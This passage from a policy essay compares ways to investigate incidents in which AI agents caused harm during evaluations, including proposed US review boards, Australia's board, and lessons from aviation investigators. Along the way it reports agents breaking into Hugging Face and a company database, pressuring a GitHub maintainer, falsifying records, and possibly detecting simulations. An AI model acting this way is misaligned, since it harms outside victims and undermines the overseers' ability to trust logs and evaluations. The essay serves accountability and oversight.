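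Neither account mentions subpoenas. Rules on "access to information" could give the board power to demand records or just set a procedure for handling what companies volunteer. Whether the board could demand records is probably the most important question about the bill, because a board that depended on cooperation would repeat a known weakness of the Cyber Safety Review Board.

The voting rule could also block investigations when members have conflicts of interest. Suppose the law required a majority of the whole board to open a case, and two of its five members had to step aside because of ties to the developer. All three remaining members would have to agree. If a third member had a conflict, the board could not open the case. The law should base the majority only on members who are free to vote, or provide substitutes.

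Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a stronger board in September. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent body with five members, subpoena power and a duty to publish its findings. SC Media adds that the president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would also examine near-misses and failures of regulatory oversight, and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near-misses. (A separate Senate bill for an AI Safety Board mainly concerns access to models before release.)

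Markey's version is better on independence. CISA helped to write the October guidance on agent incidents, so a board inside CISA might have to decide whether the agency's own advice had failed. KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* also reports that CISA has had no Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025. House Democrats quoted in MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps* say the agency has lost nearly 1,000 employees since then, about a third of its workforce. However, a host department does not always control its investigators. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law forbids it to take instructions on how it conducts an investigation. The ROOT CAUSE Act would need a similar clause.

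Both bills were still proposals in early December. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Torres's support may help the ROOT CAUSE Act survive the change to a Democratic majority. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complain that the government isn't enforcing existing laws.

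### Would a small intrusion qualify?

The ROOT CAUSE board would investigate "major" cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The intrusion into Hugging Face would have a good chance of qualifying, since it affected several companies and involved hundreds of agents. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a single company's database probably would not. The false police tip might not count as a cyber incident at all, because no system was hacked. The imaginary Belgian retailer may also fall outside the board's remit, because it is not an American organisation.

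Markey's bill concentrates on federal civilian systems and other systems that support critical infrastructure. A small company outside those sectors would have little chance of an investigation under it either. The near-miss system might record the event, but that might not lead to one.

A board must be selective, because it could not complete its reviews if it investigated every guessed password. The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews in about three years. But an incident's size is a poor guide to how much investigators can learn from it. Irregular's faulty environment produced several fairly small incidents that together exposed a weakness shared by more than one developer.

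Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board, whose members the government appointed in May 2026, has a better rule for choosing cases. According to UNSW's *IFCyber director appointed to Cyber Incident Review Board* (2026), it can review a group of similar incidents that share an attack method, a type of system or a known flaw. Australian law also lets the board review an incident because its methods were novel or complex, and lets an affected organisation refer one, so a small business could at least ask for a review.

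An American board could combine these approaches. It would have to open an inquiry when agents had falsified records or entered the systems of several organisations, and would vote on whether to investigate other incidents. It would also review small incidents as a group each year. That review would depend on reports of small incidents, most of which current reporting laws would miss because their triggers are tied to catastrophe.

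### Four kinds of investigator

A regulator, a legislature or an investigator hired by the company could also look into an incident. The ratings below are rough and assume a permanent board with subpoena power and its own staff.

| | Permanent board | Regulator | Legislative committee | Investigator hired by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | High, unless politicians remove its members | Independent of the company, but may have approved the test itself | Independent of the company, but partisan | Depends on terms the company accepts |
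| Access | Can compel records and testimony | Can compel them within its legal remit | Can compel them if the majority agrees | Only what the company offers, which may include the model |
| Speed | First facts in weeks, full report in a year or more | Can suspend tests in days, but findings take longer | Hearings within weeks, reports much later | Weeks |
| Expertise | Good, if it can recruit | Good only in fields it already supervises | Mostly borrowed from witnesses | The best available in 2026 |
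| Publication | Required by law | Often delayed until enforcement ends | Public hearings, selective documents | Subject to the company's redactions |

On the 2026 record, the hired investigator was faster. Wijk and colleagues published 44 days after the last attack on Hugging Face, while the Microsoft review took nearly eight months from its announcement. But the company-run inquiry had a much narrower scope, and a board could also publish some facts early. The NTSB usually issues a preliminary report within about 30 days of an air accident and can make urgent recommendations at any time.

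A legislature is best placed to ask why the government did not act. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Branch (2026) wanted Congress to hold immediate hearings and obtain all the incident reports. He particularly wanted to know what happened after Hugging Face repelled the agents but before OpenAI noticed them. That is a good question, and OpenAI's outside investigators had no mandate to pursue it. But members in the minority can usually only write letters, as Representative Casar did. From January, committee chairs from his party will be able to issue subpoenas, though their staff would still need help to read a transcript millions of tokens long.

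A regulator can order a company to stop, which makes it harder for staff to be candid with it. A board should not have that power. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would apply computer-crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and to developers who fail to take reasonable precautions against an agent's known hacking abilities. The bill might close the gap that makes unplanned access hard to prosecute today, but it would also make staff less willing to be candid, because every engineer would have a strong reason to speak to a lawyer before speaking to an investigator.

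The board's investigation and a prosecution can coexist if the board shares its factual records but withholds its interviews and analysis from prosecutors. Prosecutors can question the same witnesses separately, with the usual protections. Some cases would become harder to prove, but that seems acceptable in exchange for learning why an evaluation affected outsiders.

### When the evaluator is a government

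Each of the four arrangements would have weaknesses in dealing with AISI's July incident. METR's planned review would be quick and expert, but METR belongs to the same small community of evaluators as AISI and would work by invitation. Britain's data-protection regulator could examine any personal data that the agents handled, but probably not the pressure they put on the GitHub maintainer. A parliamentary committee could question the responsible minister in public, but MPs from the governing party usually hold most of the seats.

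A permanent board would work better outside the department that runs AISI. The NTSB is a precedent. After an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, it examined the conduct of both the Army and the government's own air traffic controllers. If an agent being evaluated by the National Security Agency or NIST caused an incident, a board inside CISA would be investigating close colleagues. A permanent board would also need members with security clearance and a rule that victims can learn what happened to their own systems, even when the evaluation is secret.

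### When an incident crosses borders

Suppose an evaluator in California tests a local developer's model and the agent enters the Belgian retailer's database. An American board could compel the evaluator and developer to hand over evidence, but might have no mandate to open the case. Belgium's data-protection regulator would have a mandate but little practical way to obtain the transcripts, and a Belgian parliamentary committee would have even less. An investigator hired by the developer could visit both countries next week, because an investigation based on consent doesn't require a treaty, but few companies would pay for one over a loss of $60,000.

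Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention sets out how countries work together on air crash investigations. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the evidence and comment on the draft report.

The location of an AI incident is harder to define, since the agent, the victim and the machines connecting them may be in different countries. It would be most practical for the evaluator's country to lead the investigation, because its courts have jurisdiction over the transcripts and the staff. The victim's country and the developer's country would send representatives with access to the same evidence. Without an agreement on these roles, Australia's board could review OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian health portal but would struggle to enforce a demand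 for records held in California.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

AI investigators have one large advantage over air-crash investigators because they can rerun an incident if they have the model and a good simulation. They can restart an agent just before its decisive action and see what it does. If it attacks in only 2% of reruns, the chance of seeing at least one attack in 200 independent reruns is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Investigators can then change one fact at a time, as Anthropic did in its own reruns.

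Failing to reproduce an attack is weaker evidence than reproducing one. By the rule of three, 50 reruns without an attack are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The outside system may also have changed since the incident, and a model may detect that it is now in a simulation. Reruns show what the model does but may not show why. Ezell and colleagues recall that when an update made one of OpenAI's chatbots excessively flattering, the company thought the cause might be a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

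Critics can fairly object that the evidence is private. A plane crash leaves wreckage that outsiders can see, whereas an evaluator may be the only organisation that knows an incident occurred, and agents can falsify the records. Supporters of a board can answer that aircraft have flight recorders because regulators require them. The NTSB cannot order an airline to install one. An AI board would also need a separate law requiring evaluators to keep tamper-resistant logs and a usable copy of each model. Without that law, a subpoena might produce very little.

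The pace of change is another difficulty. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but a developer may have retired a model long before a board finishes an 18-month inquiry. Many causes, however, outlast the model. Ezell and colleagues point to a method that aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, poor supervision, and organisational influences. In the Irregular cases, the unsafe act was an agent's attack on a real company, and the conditions included a live connection and a duplicated name. Nobody had tested the connection, which was a failure of supervision. The short deadlines for running thousands of simulations may have been an organisational influence. Only the unsafe act depends much on which model was running. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) argues that a board must be able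 to adapt along with the systems it studies. This would be easier if the law fixed the board's powers and left its methods to the staff.

Finding qualified people may be the hardest problem. Most people who understand these agents work or have worked for developers, or rely on them for access. A proposal in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, calls for full-time members from government, industry and civil society with deep knowledge of AI. Members would then at least not be investigating competitors in their spare time, but they would have to give up shares and salaries that the government can't match. The NTSB has also always relied on manufacturers' engineers, and a RAND review that the NTSB commissioned warned in 1999 that their employers' fear of lawsuits could distort the work.

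In aviation investigations, the company's experts work under the investigators' direction. An AI board could do the same with a few dozen permanent staff. They would choose the transcripts, run the models and write the analysis, while the developer's engineers explained how the system worked. The affected party's engineers should have the same status as the developer's. Hugging Face would easily qualify for it under the NTSB's rules, since its systems were involved and it has technical staff. The GitHub maintainer might not, so the board should be able to pay for advisers to people in that position.
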